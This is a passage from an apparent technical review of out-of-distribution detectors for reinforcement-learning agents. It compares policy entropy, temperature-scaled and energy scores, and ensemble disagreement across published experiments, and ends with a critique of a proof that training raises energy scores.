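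The same thing happens with ordinary moves. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, trained agents on a 7-by-7 grid with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and measured the difference in probability between two equally good moves. An even split would give 0, and putting all the probability on one move would give 1. The average difference was between 0.70 and 0.81. If the two moves share all the probability, a difference of 0.81 means that one has about 0.905 and the other 0.095.

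A detector can give very different scores to two equally good policies. In the same familiar state, one training run might produce a maximum action probability of 0.55 and another 0.95. If the designer knows which actions are acceptable, adding up their probabilities removes the problem. Otherwise, the designer has to test the detector on the network it will monitor, since results from another training run may not carry over.

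Ma and colleagues also argue that overconfidence carries over to unfamiliar inputs. Logits change continuously with the input, so if one answer's logit is far ahead on a training example, it will also be well ahead on nearby inputs, but the correct answer can change abruptly. Charniak describes a case that fits this argument, in which a value-based agent trained with a single goal location kept heading there after the goal had moved. The agent's position and the goal's position are separate cells of the input grid, so moving the goal changes only a small part of the input. If the logits barely change as a result, any score computed from them will also barely change.

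Reinforcement learning can produce calibrated probabilities if the reward depends on them. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question was yes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On synthetic questions, models trained with PPO had a calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.239 for those trained with GRPO. GRPO's error was high because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and removing this step reduced the error to 0.002.

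But in this experiment, the calibrated number is the action. If the answer is yes 70% of the time, the best policy states "70%" with probability 1, so its maximum action probability is 1 and its entropy is 0. A policy therefore needs a separate output for calibrated confidence. Ma and colleagues had their model write a confidence value after each answer and rewarded that value separately. The average calibration error fell to 0.128, with accuracy at 60.8%.

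### Entropy bonuses

Many training methods reward randomness so that the agent keeps trying different actions. At each step they add α·H(s) to the reward, where H(s) is the policy entropy and α sets the size of the bonus. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the optimal policy under this objective:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α), with the sum over all available actions b.

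Q(s, a) is the *action value*, the expected return after taking action a, which here includes later entropy bonuses. Researchers often also call α a temperature, but it is used during training, whereas T rescales the logits of a trained network.

If two actions have values of 0.70 and 0.60, the optimal probability of the better one is 0.525 when α is 1, 0.731 when α is 0.1 and 0.99995 when α is 0.01. These probabilities differ only because of α, which the designer sets to control exploration.

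Lochab and colleagues prove that, with a small bonus, the best policy divides its probability evenly among correct answers, which are equally good actions. They also state that wrong answers get zero probability, but the formula gives them a little. With two correct answers, two wrong ones and an α of 0.1, each correct answer gets 0.49998 and each wrong one about 0.00002. Real training may not get close to an even split. When Charniak added a term that discouraged high probabilities and faded it out during training, the average difference in probability between equally good moves fell only to between 0.54 and 0.67.

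Entropy bonuses also weaken the case for using policy entropy to detect out-of-distribution states. Sedlmeier and colleagues expected training to lower the entropy in the states an agent visits, but a bonus raises it there. Some methods adjust the bonus's weight α automatically to keep the average entropy at or above a target, so the typical entropy of a familiar state partly reflects that target. The bonus may leave the ranking of states by entropy unchanged, because individual states can still lie above or below the average. But a threshold applies to only one policy, so the designer has to set a new one after retraining with a different bonus.

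### States where the choice doesn't matter

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that in many states the choice of action does not affect what happens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Boosted by External Knowledge* (2017) gives the example of moving left or right, which matters only when a collision is coming.

Suppose all four actions in such a state have a value of 5, and the detector applies a softmax to these values. The four logits are equal, so at every temperature the maximum probability is 0.25 and the entropy is log 4, its highest possible value. The detector therefore gives a familiar, harmless state the highest possible out-of-distribution score, regardless of T.

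Familiar states in which all actions have equal logits limit the detector's AUROC. If they make up 30% of familiar states and every unfamiliar state has at least slightly unequal logits, the detector misranks at least 30% of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar states. Its AUROC then can't exceed 0.70, however well it ranks the other pairs.

The energy score avoids this problem. At T = 1, it is 5 + log 4, or 6.39, for the state above. But if the agent is about to crash whatever it does, and all four values are −5, the score is −3.61, so a familiar state with low action values can look unfamiliar.

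A policy trained to the optimum with an entropy bonus gives equal probabilities to actions with equal values. Without the bonus, policy-gradient training doesn't force their logits to be equal, and chance may make one action more probable than the others.

Ignoring out-of-distribution flags in states where the predicted action values are nearly equal is risky, because the network may also predict nearly equal values in an unfamiliar state where the choice matters a great deal. It is safer to add a second signal that doesn't depend on the actions, such as the distance to the nearest training states.

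### Continuous actions

A robot's action is often a continuous quantity, such as the force applied to a joint. The policy network then usually outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian distribution, and the agent draws its action from that. There are no logits to divide, but tempering still has a meaning, since it amounts to raising the distribution to the power 1/T and renormalizing:

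π(a | s)^(1/T) ∝ exp(−(a − μ)² / (2Tσ²))

This is again a Gaussian with mean μ, and its variance is Tσ² instead of σ². The entropy of a Gaussian is ½·log(2πeσ²), so tempering changes it to

H_T(s) = ½·log(2πeσ²) + ½·log T

Temperature scaling adds the same amount to the entropy in every state. For example, two states with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 have entropies of −0.88 and 0.73 at T = 1, and −0.19 and 1.42 at T = 4. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) The gap stays at 1.61, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. The peak of the distribution, the continuous counterpart of the maximum probability, shrinks by a factor of √T in every state, so its ranking doesn't change either. With d action dimensions, the added term is (d/2)·log T, which is also the same in every state.

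Tuning T therefore does not help a detector that uses the entropy or peak density of a Gaussian policy as its score. Both scores depend only on σ, and some policies use one learned σ for all states. For those policies, both scores are the same in every state, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The result depends on the Gaussian form. Tempering can change the ranking for a mixture of several Gaussians, or for a policy that squashes its actions into a fixed range if the designer tempers the Gaussian before the squashing. For an ordinary Gaussian policy, the designer needs a different signal, such as disagreement among several networks or the energy score for Gaussian policies described below with the teacher experiments.

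### Temperatures in units of reward

A DQN's action values are amounts of future reward, so the temperature that divides them is also measured in reward. With values of 4, 2, 1 and 0, as in the four-action example, the softmax at T = 1 gives the best action a probability of 0.83. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the values become 40, 20, 10 and 0. The best action stays the same, but its probability at T = 1 rises to 0.999999998, and returning it to 0.83 requires T = 10.

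The values can also change scale within a single task. Consider a corridor where the agent moves left or right, the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.99. A wrong move costs two extra steps, so the difference in value between the two moves at a distance of n steps is

0.99ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ⁺² ≈ 0.0199 × 0.99ⁿ

| Distance to goal | Difference in value | Maximum probability, T = 1 | Maximum probability, T = 0.005 |
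|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.0163 | 0.504 | 0.963 |
| 100 steps | 0.0073 | 0.502 | 0.811 |

The correct action is equally obvious at both distances from the goal, but the farther state always appears more out-of-distribution. Changing the temperature cannot reverse this order because there are only two actions.

ODIN's usual temperature range, 1 to 1000, suits the logits of image classifiers but is meaningless for action values. Taricco similarly notes that a fixed α often fails to carry over between tasks with different reward scales. A designer can make the choice of T independent of the units of reward by first dividing the action values by their typical spread over familiar states, but this does not remove the effect of distance.

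### States that depend on earlier actions

Successive states are similar, so a detector's errors come in runs. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which distorts a whole series of readings in the same way.

Suppose a detector falsely flags 5% of ordinary steps and each run of the task lasts 100 steps. If the false alarms were independent, 99.4% of runs would contain at least one. If they always came in blocks of 20, only about a quarter of runs would contain any, but each of those runs would have 20 in a row. The false positive rate per step is the same in both cases, so a designer who cares about interruptions should set the threshold by the share of runs with a false alarm. Confidence intervals should also treat runs as the independent units, because a thousand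 consecutive states contain far less information than a thousand unrelated images.

The agent's actions also determine which states the detector can check. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) warn in *GalilAI* that an agent can miss a change in its environment if its policy never leads it to the part that changed. Even when it gets there, the observations may fit a familiar explanation. In their example, an agent has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds, and then an engine fails. The agent may attribute the aircraft's behavior to a strong crosswind and increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. A seasoned pilot might swing the aircraft from side to side and discover that it responds poorly.

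GalilAI automates this kind of experiment. Suppose a robot trained on cubes of many weights fails to lift a new one. GalilAI first finds the training environments most like the current one, which are those with heavy cubes. It then searches for a sequence of actions whose results split these environments and the new one into two clearly separated groups. If the cube is just heavy, the new environment behaves like the others and isn't separated from them. If the robot has a broken actuator, the right actions put the new environment in a group of its own, and GalilAI flags it. The method needs access to the training environments, and its experiments may be unsafe on a real aircraft.

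### Which changes can affect the logits

Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish *sensory* anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from *semantic* anomalies, which change how the environment responds to its actions. Hodge and colleagues' example of a sensory change is driving at night after training by day, and their example of a semantic change is altered tire friction. *DEEDEE* (2025) uses the same terms and counts changes in wind or gravity as semantic. For classifiers, a semantic change usually means new classes, so the term can be confusing. Neither definition covers a change in the task, such as a new goal or reward.

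A score computed from the logits for a single state can reflect only the information in that state, so when a detector could detect a change depends on the kind of change.

| What changes | Example | When the score can change |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A smudged lens, or night instead of day | Immediately, if the new observation alters the logits |
| Dynamics | A failed engine, or less tire friction | Only once the agent reaches states that look different |
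| Task, visible in the state | The goal moves to another room | Immediately, if the logits respond to the goal's position |
| Task, not visible in the state | A square that used to earn a reward now brings a penalty | Never, unless the agent's later states come to look different |

A policy with memory is a partial exception. Its logits also depend on earlier observations, so a change in dynamics can affect them even when the current observation looks ordinary. A policy that receives its past rewards as input could also respond to a hidden change in the task.

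Some changes in dynamics have no visible effect for a long time. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) considers cases where the dynamics change but the agent performs as well as before. A car with worn brakes, for example, may drive normally until it has to stop suddenly. In such cases, the maximum probability may give no warning until the emergency has begun, when a human has little time to take over.

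Temperature scaling can also miss faulty observations. A frozen camera keeps sending the same ordinary picture, so the policy's logits stay the same, and so does every score computed from them, at any temperature. Detecting the fault requires a method that compares successive states, because the only sign of it is that the picture doesn't change while the agent moves.

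## Policy entropy and network disagreement tested on trained agents

The earliest detectors for trained agents left the temperature at 1. Some measured the entropy of a single policy, and others measured the disagreement among several networks given the same state. Their results, from 2020 to 2022, are the baseline that temperature scaling must improve on.

### Policy entropy in CoinRun

Sedlmeier and colleagues named their entropy detector PEOC, short for "policy entropy out-of-distribution classifier". It is a one-class detector, so the designer needs examples only of familiar states. It can reach an AUROC of 1 only if the policy entropy H(s) is lower in every familiar state than in every unfamiliar one.

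The test environment was CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent receives a 64-by-64 color image and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding obstacles, chasms and moving enemies. In each training run, PPO trained a policy on four levels for 2.5 million steps. The finished policy then replayed those four levels, followed by a series of new levels from the unrestricted generator. All states from the replayed levels counted as familiar, and all states from the new levels as unfamiliar.

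Sedlmeier and colleagues carried out 40 training runs but kept only the eight in which the return converged to the maximum of 10. The results therefore describe agents that had mastered the four levels they trained on. Each test set held about 20,000 states, half of them unfamiliar. The familiar half is much less varied than its size suggests, because all of it comes from four levels.

The experiments compared PEOC with three detectors that did not use the policy: an autoencoder, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL. The autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct familiar images, and a large reconstruction error marks an image as unfamiliar. SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL train a network to distinguish familiar images from artificial outliers, produced by one generator network in SO-GAAL and several in MO-GAAL. All three detectors ran with default settings, so tuning might have improved their results.

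| Detector | Median AUROC over eight runs |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the final policy | 0.63 |

No detector separated the states perfectly in any run. The final policy's entropy was also unreliable, with AUROCs ranging from 0.52 to 0.76 across eight policies that had all reached the same return. The early policy's AUROCs ranged only from 0.71 to 0.78.

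Oddly, the early policy did better. Sedlmeier and colleagues had predicted that training would lower the entropy in the states an agent visits, and it did. But detection improves only if entropy falls more in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones. The hypothesis also can't explain why entropy worked after the first of about 150 updates, when training had barely begun. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that help it earn reward.

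The early result has a mathematical link to temperature scaling. A policy network usually starts out choosing almost at random, with small differences between its logits. For such a policy

H(s) ≈ log N − Var(z)/2

where N is the number of actions and Var(z) is the variance of the logits across them. With logits of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, for example, the variance is 0.005 and the entropy is about 1.384, just below the maximum of 1.386. At a high temperature, any policy's entropy takes the same form:

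H_T(s) ≈ log N − Var(z)/(2T²)

If the early policy was still nearly random, its entropy ranked states by the variance of their logits. Applying a high temperature to the final policy would also rank states by logit variance, but the final policy might still do worse than the early one because its logits come from a later stage of training. Sedlmeier and colleagues did not test this, although doing so requires only the final policy's recorded action probabilities.

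A designer could keep the early network as a detector and use the final one to choose actions. But Sedlmeier and colleagues compared only two snapshots, and finding the best snapshot for a new task would require examples of unfamiliar states, which a one-class detector is not supposed to need.

### Disagreement among PPO policies

Networks trained on the same task should give similar outputs where their training data determined the answer, and may differ elsewhere. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, used this idea to build detectors for PPO agents. They obtained four sets of logits for each state, one from each of four sub-models, and computed

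D(s) = (1/N) Σ std(z₁(a), z₂(a), z₃(a), z₄(a)), with the sum over all N actions a.

Here std is the standard deviation. Suppose that two actions are equally good in a familiar state and all four sub-models output logits of (3, 3, 0, 0). In an unfamiliar state, two sub-models output (8, 0, 0, 0) and the other two output (4, 0, 0, 0). The maximum probability of the averaged distribution is 0.48 in the familiar state and 0.97 in the unfamiliar one, so it wrongly ranks the familiar state as more unfamiliar. D ranks the two states correctly, at 0 in the familiar state and 0.5 in the unfamiliar one.

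Dividing all the logits by T divides D by T in every state, so temperature cannot change this detector's AUROC. Like the energy score, D depends on the overall level of the logits, so it can show disagreement between sub-models even when their action probabilities are identical. This may matter little in practice, since Bykovets and colleagues got very similar results with a measure computed from the probabilities.

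They compared four ways of producing the sub-models:

- An ensemble consists of four separate networks.
- Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off a random set of its units on each pass, so four passes give four answers.
- Monte Carlo DropConnect switches off random weights instead of units.
- Masksembles uses one network with four fixed masks, each of which leaves a different but overlapping set of units switched on.

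Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced the last method for image classifiers. A number S controls how much the masks overlap. Each mask keeps a fraction 1/S of the units, so two random masks share about 1/S² of them and together cover 2/S − 1/S². Their overlap, as a share of the units that either one uses, is therefore

(1/S²) / (2/S − 1/S²) = 1/(2S − 1)

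At S = 1 the masks are identical, so there is effectively one network. At S = 2 the overlap is one third, and as S grows the sub-models approach a true ensemble. However, in a layer of fixed width, each sub-model at S = 2 uses only half the units.

Bykovets and colleagues tested the detectors on two kinds of unfamiliar state. For four simulated robots, they changed the gravity, friction, wind resistance and limb sizes. The robots' actions are continuous, so they computed D from the means of the Gaussian action distributions instead of from logits. For four Atari games, they took states from recordings of people playing advanced levels that the agents had never reached. The table shows their results averaged over the four robots, over the four games and, for reward, over all eight tasks.

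| Score | AUROC, robots | AUROC, games | Reward compared with ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, Masksembles | 0.78 | 0.75 | 86% |
| Disagreement, dropout | 0.53 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Disagreement, DropConnect | 0.47 | 0.66 | 57% |
| Disagreement, ensemble | 0.79 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Maximum probability | not applicable | 0.51 | |
| Entropy | not reported | 0.49 | |

Maximum probability and entropy were no better than guessing, with AUROCs from 0.45 to 0.53 across the four games, even though the table uses the best result from any of the four methods. Bykovets and colleagues attribute this to states with several equally good actions and to the entropy bonus used in training. The scores came from the average of four sub-models' distributions, so an ordinary PPO network might do somewhat better or worse.

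Entropy did worse on the Atari games than the median of 0.63 for the final CoinRun policies. The two results are hard to compare because the unfamiliar CoinRun states came from the agent's own play and the Atari ones from human play. The entropy of a fully trained policy did not detect unfamiliar states well in either study.

The ensemble's average of 0.79 on the robots is misleading because it includes 0.98 for Walker2d, a two-legged robot whose ensemble policy had collapsed. That policy produced almost no variation in its familiar states, which made them easy to recognize. Without Walker2d, the average is 0.73. Dropout had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.43 on two robots, meaning that its sub-models tended to agree more under altered physics than under normal physics.

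Disagreement among the networks that predict return worked about as well as disagreement among the policies when both used Masksembles. But disagreement among the return networks could also be high in familiar states. Ant, a four-legged robot, starts each episode slightly above the floor, and this disagreement was high until the robot landed. Actions make little difference while the robot is in the air, so a flag there would be a false alarm.

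### The cost in reward and computing

Computing the entropy, maximum probability or a tempered score from an existing policy requires only one network and one forward pass. Training doesn't change, so the agent loses no reward. Disagreement detectors have greater drawbacks, and in the PPO study the largest was usually a drop in the agent's performance.

*Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Hausknecht and Wagener, 2022) explains why dropout does so much damage. PPO limits each update using the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Suppose the network gives an action a probability of 0.6 with one random set of units switched off, and 0.3 with another. The ratio is 0.5 even though no weight has changed, and PPO treats this as a large change in the policy. In the paper's tests on an untrained network with four actions, switching off 10% of the units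 changed the most likely action in 18% of repeated passes.

They remedy this by storing the set of switched-off units with each action and reusing it in the update. With 10% dropout, ordinary PPO reached 61% of its normal reward on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 27% on Walker2d. Reusing the stored sets raised these figures to 95% and 91%. Bykovets and colleagues do not describe such a step, so some of their dropout agents' loss of reward may be avoidable.

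Each of the four networks in an ensemble played in its own copies of the environment, but all four learned from the pooled experience. About three quarters of each network's data therefore came from the other three, although PPO is designed to update a policy using recent data from that same policy. Bykovets and colleagues suspect that this kept the networks from learning well.

Training the four networks separately did not solve the problem. On Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, the separately trained networks earned an average reward of 171 when they acted alone and 0.4 when the agent averaged their actions. Each network had learned its own way of moving, so the averaged actions did not move the robot effectively. Disagreement between the networks was also a poor signal of unfamiliar states, with an AUROC of 0.39, because good policies can differ in familiar states too.

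An ensemble of four also needs four networks in memory. According to Bykovets and colleagues, Masksembles trains about as fast as dropout and produces all its outputs in a single pass, whereas dropout needs several. Using more sub-models improved detection in their tests, but reward stayed flat or fell slightly.

Masksembles is the strongest rival to a tempered score in this study, but the comparison was not quite even. Bykovets and colleagues gave Masksembles wider layers than the other methods on HalfCheetah, saying that extra width did not help the others. However, they took the training settings from ordinary PPO, which put every disagreement method at a disadvantage. The reward figures average only three training runs per task.

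### The 2021 benchmark

Ensembles had looked better a year earlier, in agents that learn from stored experience. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared ensembles, dropout and DropConnect on three tasks. It used DQN agents for Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, and for the video game Pong. For Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, it used DDPG, a method for continuous actions that learns a policy and a value network together. The detectors measured the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. None used softmax probabilities, so the benchmark does not directly test entropy or maximum probability.

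The Cartpole tests varied gravity, the masses, the pole's length and the force on the cart from a tenth of normal to ten times normal. For Pendulum, the range was a twentieth to twenty times normal. The Pong tests corrupted the image with Gaussian noise, random black and white pixels, motion blur or pixelation. The detectors were then evaluated on altered versions in which the trained agent failed.

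Their headline results use the best of five trials, which flatters every method. The ensemble's best AUROC on Cartpole was 0.993, for example, but its average on the same change was 0.883. Averages over the five trials give a fairer comparison:

| Task and change | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole four times as long | – | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Pendulum, gravity five times normal | 0.661 | 0.586 | – |
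| Pendulum, pole five times as heavy | 0.684 | 0.596 | – |
| Pong, strongest Gaussian noise | – | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Pong, mildest motion blur reported | – | 0.695 | 0.897 |
| Pong, milder pixelation | – | 0.589 | 0.823 |

A dash means that the paper reports no result for that combination.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles are the best of the three methods. The Pong results are good evidence for this. The ensemble had a higher average than DropConnect on eight of eleven corruptions, and averaged 0.77 over all of them to DropConnect's 0.70. On Cartpole, the two were practically tied on the one change reported for both. On Pendulum, the ensemble reached 0.60 at best and dropout did best overall, but the paper reports the ensemble on different changes from the other two methods.

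In the benchmark, larger changes also weren't always easier to detect. Stronger noise raised the ensemble's AUROC on Pong, but stronger pixelation lowered it from 0.823 to 0.634. The ensemble scored exactly the same in all five trials at each of these pixelation levels, so the trials probably reused the same trained networks. If so, the small variation between trials on Pong is weak evidence of how much the scores would vary after retraining.

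Earlier work on value networks also favored ensembles. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a value network ten output heads and measured how much they differed. They report F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of unfamiliar states caught. The best was 0.903 on LunarLander and 0.958 in a grid world, while dropout never exceeded 0.738. (If half the states are unfamiliar, flagging every state gives 0.67.)

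These results are consistent with the failure of ensembles in PPO. DQN, DDPG and similar methods reuse old experience, so several networks can learn from the same data without the mismatch that affects PPO. The training method therefore matters when choosing between an ensemble and a score from a single network.

### When every network misses the change

Disagreement can't reveal a change that none of the networks respond to. Khan and Šiljak (2026) show this in *Nothing to Disagree About* with robot world models, which predict what will happen next instead of choosing actions. They trained three predictors on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block, and then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual size, but disagreement fell by 23%. A disagreement threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary runs flagged only 2% of the slippery ones.

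A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak found that the predictors made almost no use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which is the information that would reveal a slippery floor. They therefore expect a more varied ensemble not to help. Comparing each prediction with the next camera image did reveal the change in friction.

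Mittag and colleagues found a similar gap on LunarLander. Across nine kinds of fault, disagreement among networks predicting the next state had an average AUROC of 0.720, while a detector that measured prediction error reached 0.874. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) still bases its detector on disagreement, in this case among an agent's critics, the networks that predict return.

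### Unfamiliar levels and bad actions

In all the early agent experiments, a state counts as unfamiliar because the experimenter put the agent in a new level, altered the physics or corrupted the image. The AUROC therefore measures how well a score separates these states from familiar ones, and it can't show whether the flagged actions were bad.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in an altered environment and fails because ten of them are wrong. A detector that flags all 100 states and no familiar ones has an AUROC of 1, but 90 of its flags fall on good actions. Flagging only the ten mistakes would be far more useful, but the detector would then appear to miss 90% of the unfamiliar states.

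The experiments differ in how closely their labels follow the agent's performance. Sedlmeier and colleagues do not report how well the CoinRun policies played the new levels, where running right and jumping may often have been correct. Bykovets and colleagues checked by inspection that their Atari agents did poorly in the advanced levels. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only altered environments in which the agent failed, so a correct detection in their tests does coincide with failure. But this excluded the changes that the agents could handle, which would have shown whether a detector raises needless alarms.

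The study of a value network with ten output heads comes closest to measuring trust because it compares uncertainty with return. As the grid world differed more from the training version, disagreement among the heads rose and return fell. These are averages over whole episodes, so they can show that an environment is difficult but not which recommendation to reject.

To test that, an experimenter has to judge the actions themselves, for instance by trying the alternatives from the same state in a simulator. An easier option is to let the detector decide when the agent gets help and measure the effect on return. Later experiments do this with entropy, using it alongside ODIN in a teacher that advises another agent and as a rule for when to call an expert.

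## A teacher that advises only in familiar states: ODIN, entropy and energy compared

Deng and colleagues built a system in which a detector controls when an agent gets help. A trained teacher policy recommends actions to a student that is learning a different task, and a score computed from the teacher's logits determines, in each state, whether the student gets the advice. The detector's mistakes reduce the student's reward, so this tests it more directly than sorting states into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The system uses the energy score, which they compare with maximum probability, policy entropy and ODIN. This may be the only published test of ODIN on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

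Unfiltered advice can harm the student's learning. In the four-room building, the teacher may keep sending the student to the upper-left room after the goal has moved. The student then spends its early training on moves that earn no reward, a problem known as negative transfer.

### When the student gets advice

The two tasks share the same states, actions, rewards and transition rules, so an action has the same result in any state that can occur in both. They differ only in how episodes begin. A moved goal or a new door fits this description because the state includes the goal and the door, but a change in dynamics, such as a weakened engine, does not.

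The method, energy-based transfer learning, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the energy score of the current state from the teacher's logits.
2. If the score is below a threshold τ, let the student choose the action.
3. If the score is at or above τ, use the teacher's action with probability δ(t), and otherwise the student's.
4. Update the student with PPO.

PPO is designed for data from the student's own policy, so the update weights each of the teacher's actions by π_student(a | s)/π_teacher(a | s). If the teacher gives an action a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3, that action gets a weight of 1/3.

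The threshold τ is the q-quantile of the energy scores over the states the teacher visited during its own training, so q is the detector's false positive rate on those states. At q = 0.2, the teacher would give no advice in 20% of them.

In Minigrid, the family of grid tasks that includes the four-room building, the student did about equally well for any q between 0.2 and 0.7. The student can tolerate a false alarm in half of all ordinary states because, when the teacher is silent, it chooses its own action and learns from the result, so it loses little. A person supervising a deployed policy would hardly accept that many false alarms.

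The advice fades as the probability δ(t) falls, by default linearly from 1 to 0 over the first half of the student's training. In a run of a million steps, δ(t) is 0.75 at step 125,000, so if 60% of states pass the threshold at that point, the teacher chooses 45% of the actions. Deng and colleagues also tried fixed budgets, such as advice on 10% of all steps. When q was below 0.7, students with these budgets often did worse than students trained from scratch because they received too much advice early on.

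The method assumes that the teacher is close to optimal on its original task and learned from data generated by its own policy, so the states it visits often are states it handles well. It also assumes that the state includes every difference between the tasks that affects which action is right. For example, if the student has to cook a different recipe, the teacher's network must receive the current recipe as input.

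### The scores compared

In Minigrid, Deng and colleagues plotted how each score was distributed over familiar and unfamiliar states.

| Score from the teacher's logits | Separation | Use of unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Poor | None |
| Policy entropy | Poor | None |
| ODIN | Good | To choose its settings |
| Energy | Slightly better than ODIN | None |
| Energy, with a penalty during the teacher's training | Best | In the penalty |

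These results favor ODIN over the two simple softmax scores, and energy over ODIN. But the evidence consists of histograms, which can mislead here because they depend on the scale of a score. It includes no AUROC, which would be unaffected by scale.

Suppose the best of four actions leads each of the others by 12 points in a familiar state and by 8 points in an unfamiliar one.

| Score | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
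|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, T = 1 | 0.99998 | 0.99899 |
| Maximum probability, T = 10 | 0.525 | 0.426 |

The familiar state scores higher at both T = 1 and T = 10, so the AUROC for this pair is 1 at either temperature. At T = 1 the score seems useless because both states fall into the last bar of any ordinary histogram, but a threshold of 0.9995 would separate them. At T = 10 their scores are clearly apart.

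Part of ODIN's advantage in Minigrid may therefore come from how the plots display the scores. Another part may be real, since a higher temperature can change the ranking of states with three or more available actions. A higher temperature also avoids a rounding problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of more than about 18 points gives a maximum probability of exactly 1, so the score can't distinguish between such states.

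Neither the main text nor the appendices give ODIN's temperature or the size of its input perturbation, so nobody can reproduce this part of the comparison exactly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that ODIN's results hardly depend on the exact temperature when it is high, so the missing value may not matter much if a high one was used. But how high the temperature must be depends on the size of the logits, and a policy's logits may be much larger or smaller than an image classifier's. The missing perturbation size is a bigger gap, since small changes make little sense for Minigrid's object codes.

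Minigrid can also distort a high-temperature score because it disables some of the network's seven actions depending on the situation. An agent can't move forward into a wall, pick up a key that isn't in front of it or operate a door it isn't facing. Dropping an object and declaring the task done are never available. The agent therefore has three legal actions on open floor and two in front of a wall.

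If a detector applies ODIN to the legal actions only, these two states score near 1/3 and 1/2 at a high temperature. If it uses all seven logits, it includes two that belong to actions the policy can never take and that the policy-gradient update never adjusts directly. The energy score over all seven logits has the same weakness.

ODIN can be adapted to work without unfamiliar examples, so its need for them is less of a handicap than it appears in the comparison. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the search for the perturbation size so that it needs only familiar images. A designer could also drop the perturbation, pick a high temperature in advance and set the threshold from familiar states, as Deng and colleagues do for energy.

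They attribute the failure of maximum probability and entropy to unfamiliar states with large logits, which can still produce a confident distribution. Energy doesn't solve this problem, because large logits also raise the energy score. An unfamiliar state with logits (20, 16, 15, 15) has a higher energy score than a familiar one with (10, 0, 0, 0), although maximum probability ranks the two correctly. Energy works when unfamiliar states have smaller logits than familiar ones, so the case for using it depends on whether training produces that pattern.

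### Does training raise the energy of visited states?

Deng and colleagues offer a proof that it does. Their Proposition 1 states that, as a policy approaches convergence, policy-gradient updates tend to raise the energy score of the states it visits. The argument starts with a single update. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, and let the *advantage* A(s, a) be the value of that action minus the average value of the policy's actions there. With step size η, the update changes the logit of each action j by

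Δz(j) = (η·A(s, a)/T) · (1[j = a] − π(j | s))

where 1[j = a] is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. Here T is the softmax temperature during training. The energy score changes by π(j | s) for each unit of change in z(j), so to first order

ΔE(s) = (η·A(s, a)/T) · (π(a | s) − Σ π(j | s)²)

If a is both the best and the most probable action, A(s, a) and the bracket are each at least zero, so the energy can't fall. The next step in the proof is that other actions hardly matter near convergence, because the policy almost never takes them.

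That last step is weaker than it looks, because the advantage of the best action also shrinks to zero as the policy converges. Averaging the change over all the actions the policy might take gives an exact first-order result. Advantages average to zero under the policy, so the term with the sum of squares drops out:

expected ΔE(s) = (η/T) · Σ π(a | s)² · A(s, a), with the sum over all actions a.

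This sum is positive when the more probable actions tend to be better, and it can be negative. For two actions with values of 1 and 0, where p is the probability of the better one, the sum is p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

| Probability of the better action | Expected change in energy, in units of η/T |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.072 |
| 0.3 | −0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.096 |
| 0.99 | 0.0097 |

Energy falls while the policy still prefers the worse action and rises once it prefers the better one, with smaller increases as the policy converges. The proposition's conclusion therefore holds in this example near convergence, but for a different reason than the proof gives. At p = 0.99, the expected change is 0.0097, of which 0.0001 comes from steps where the agent takes the better action and 0.0096 from the rare steps where it takes the worse one. The proof treats the contribution from those rare steps as negligible,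 but it makes up 99% of the increase.

More importantly, the proposition leaves out that the changes to the logits in one update add up to zero. This happens because 1[j = a] and π(j | s) each sum to 1 over the actions. If every state had its own logits, training would never change a state's average logit, and energy could rise only because the logits spread out around that average.

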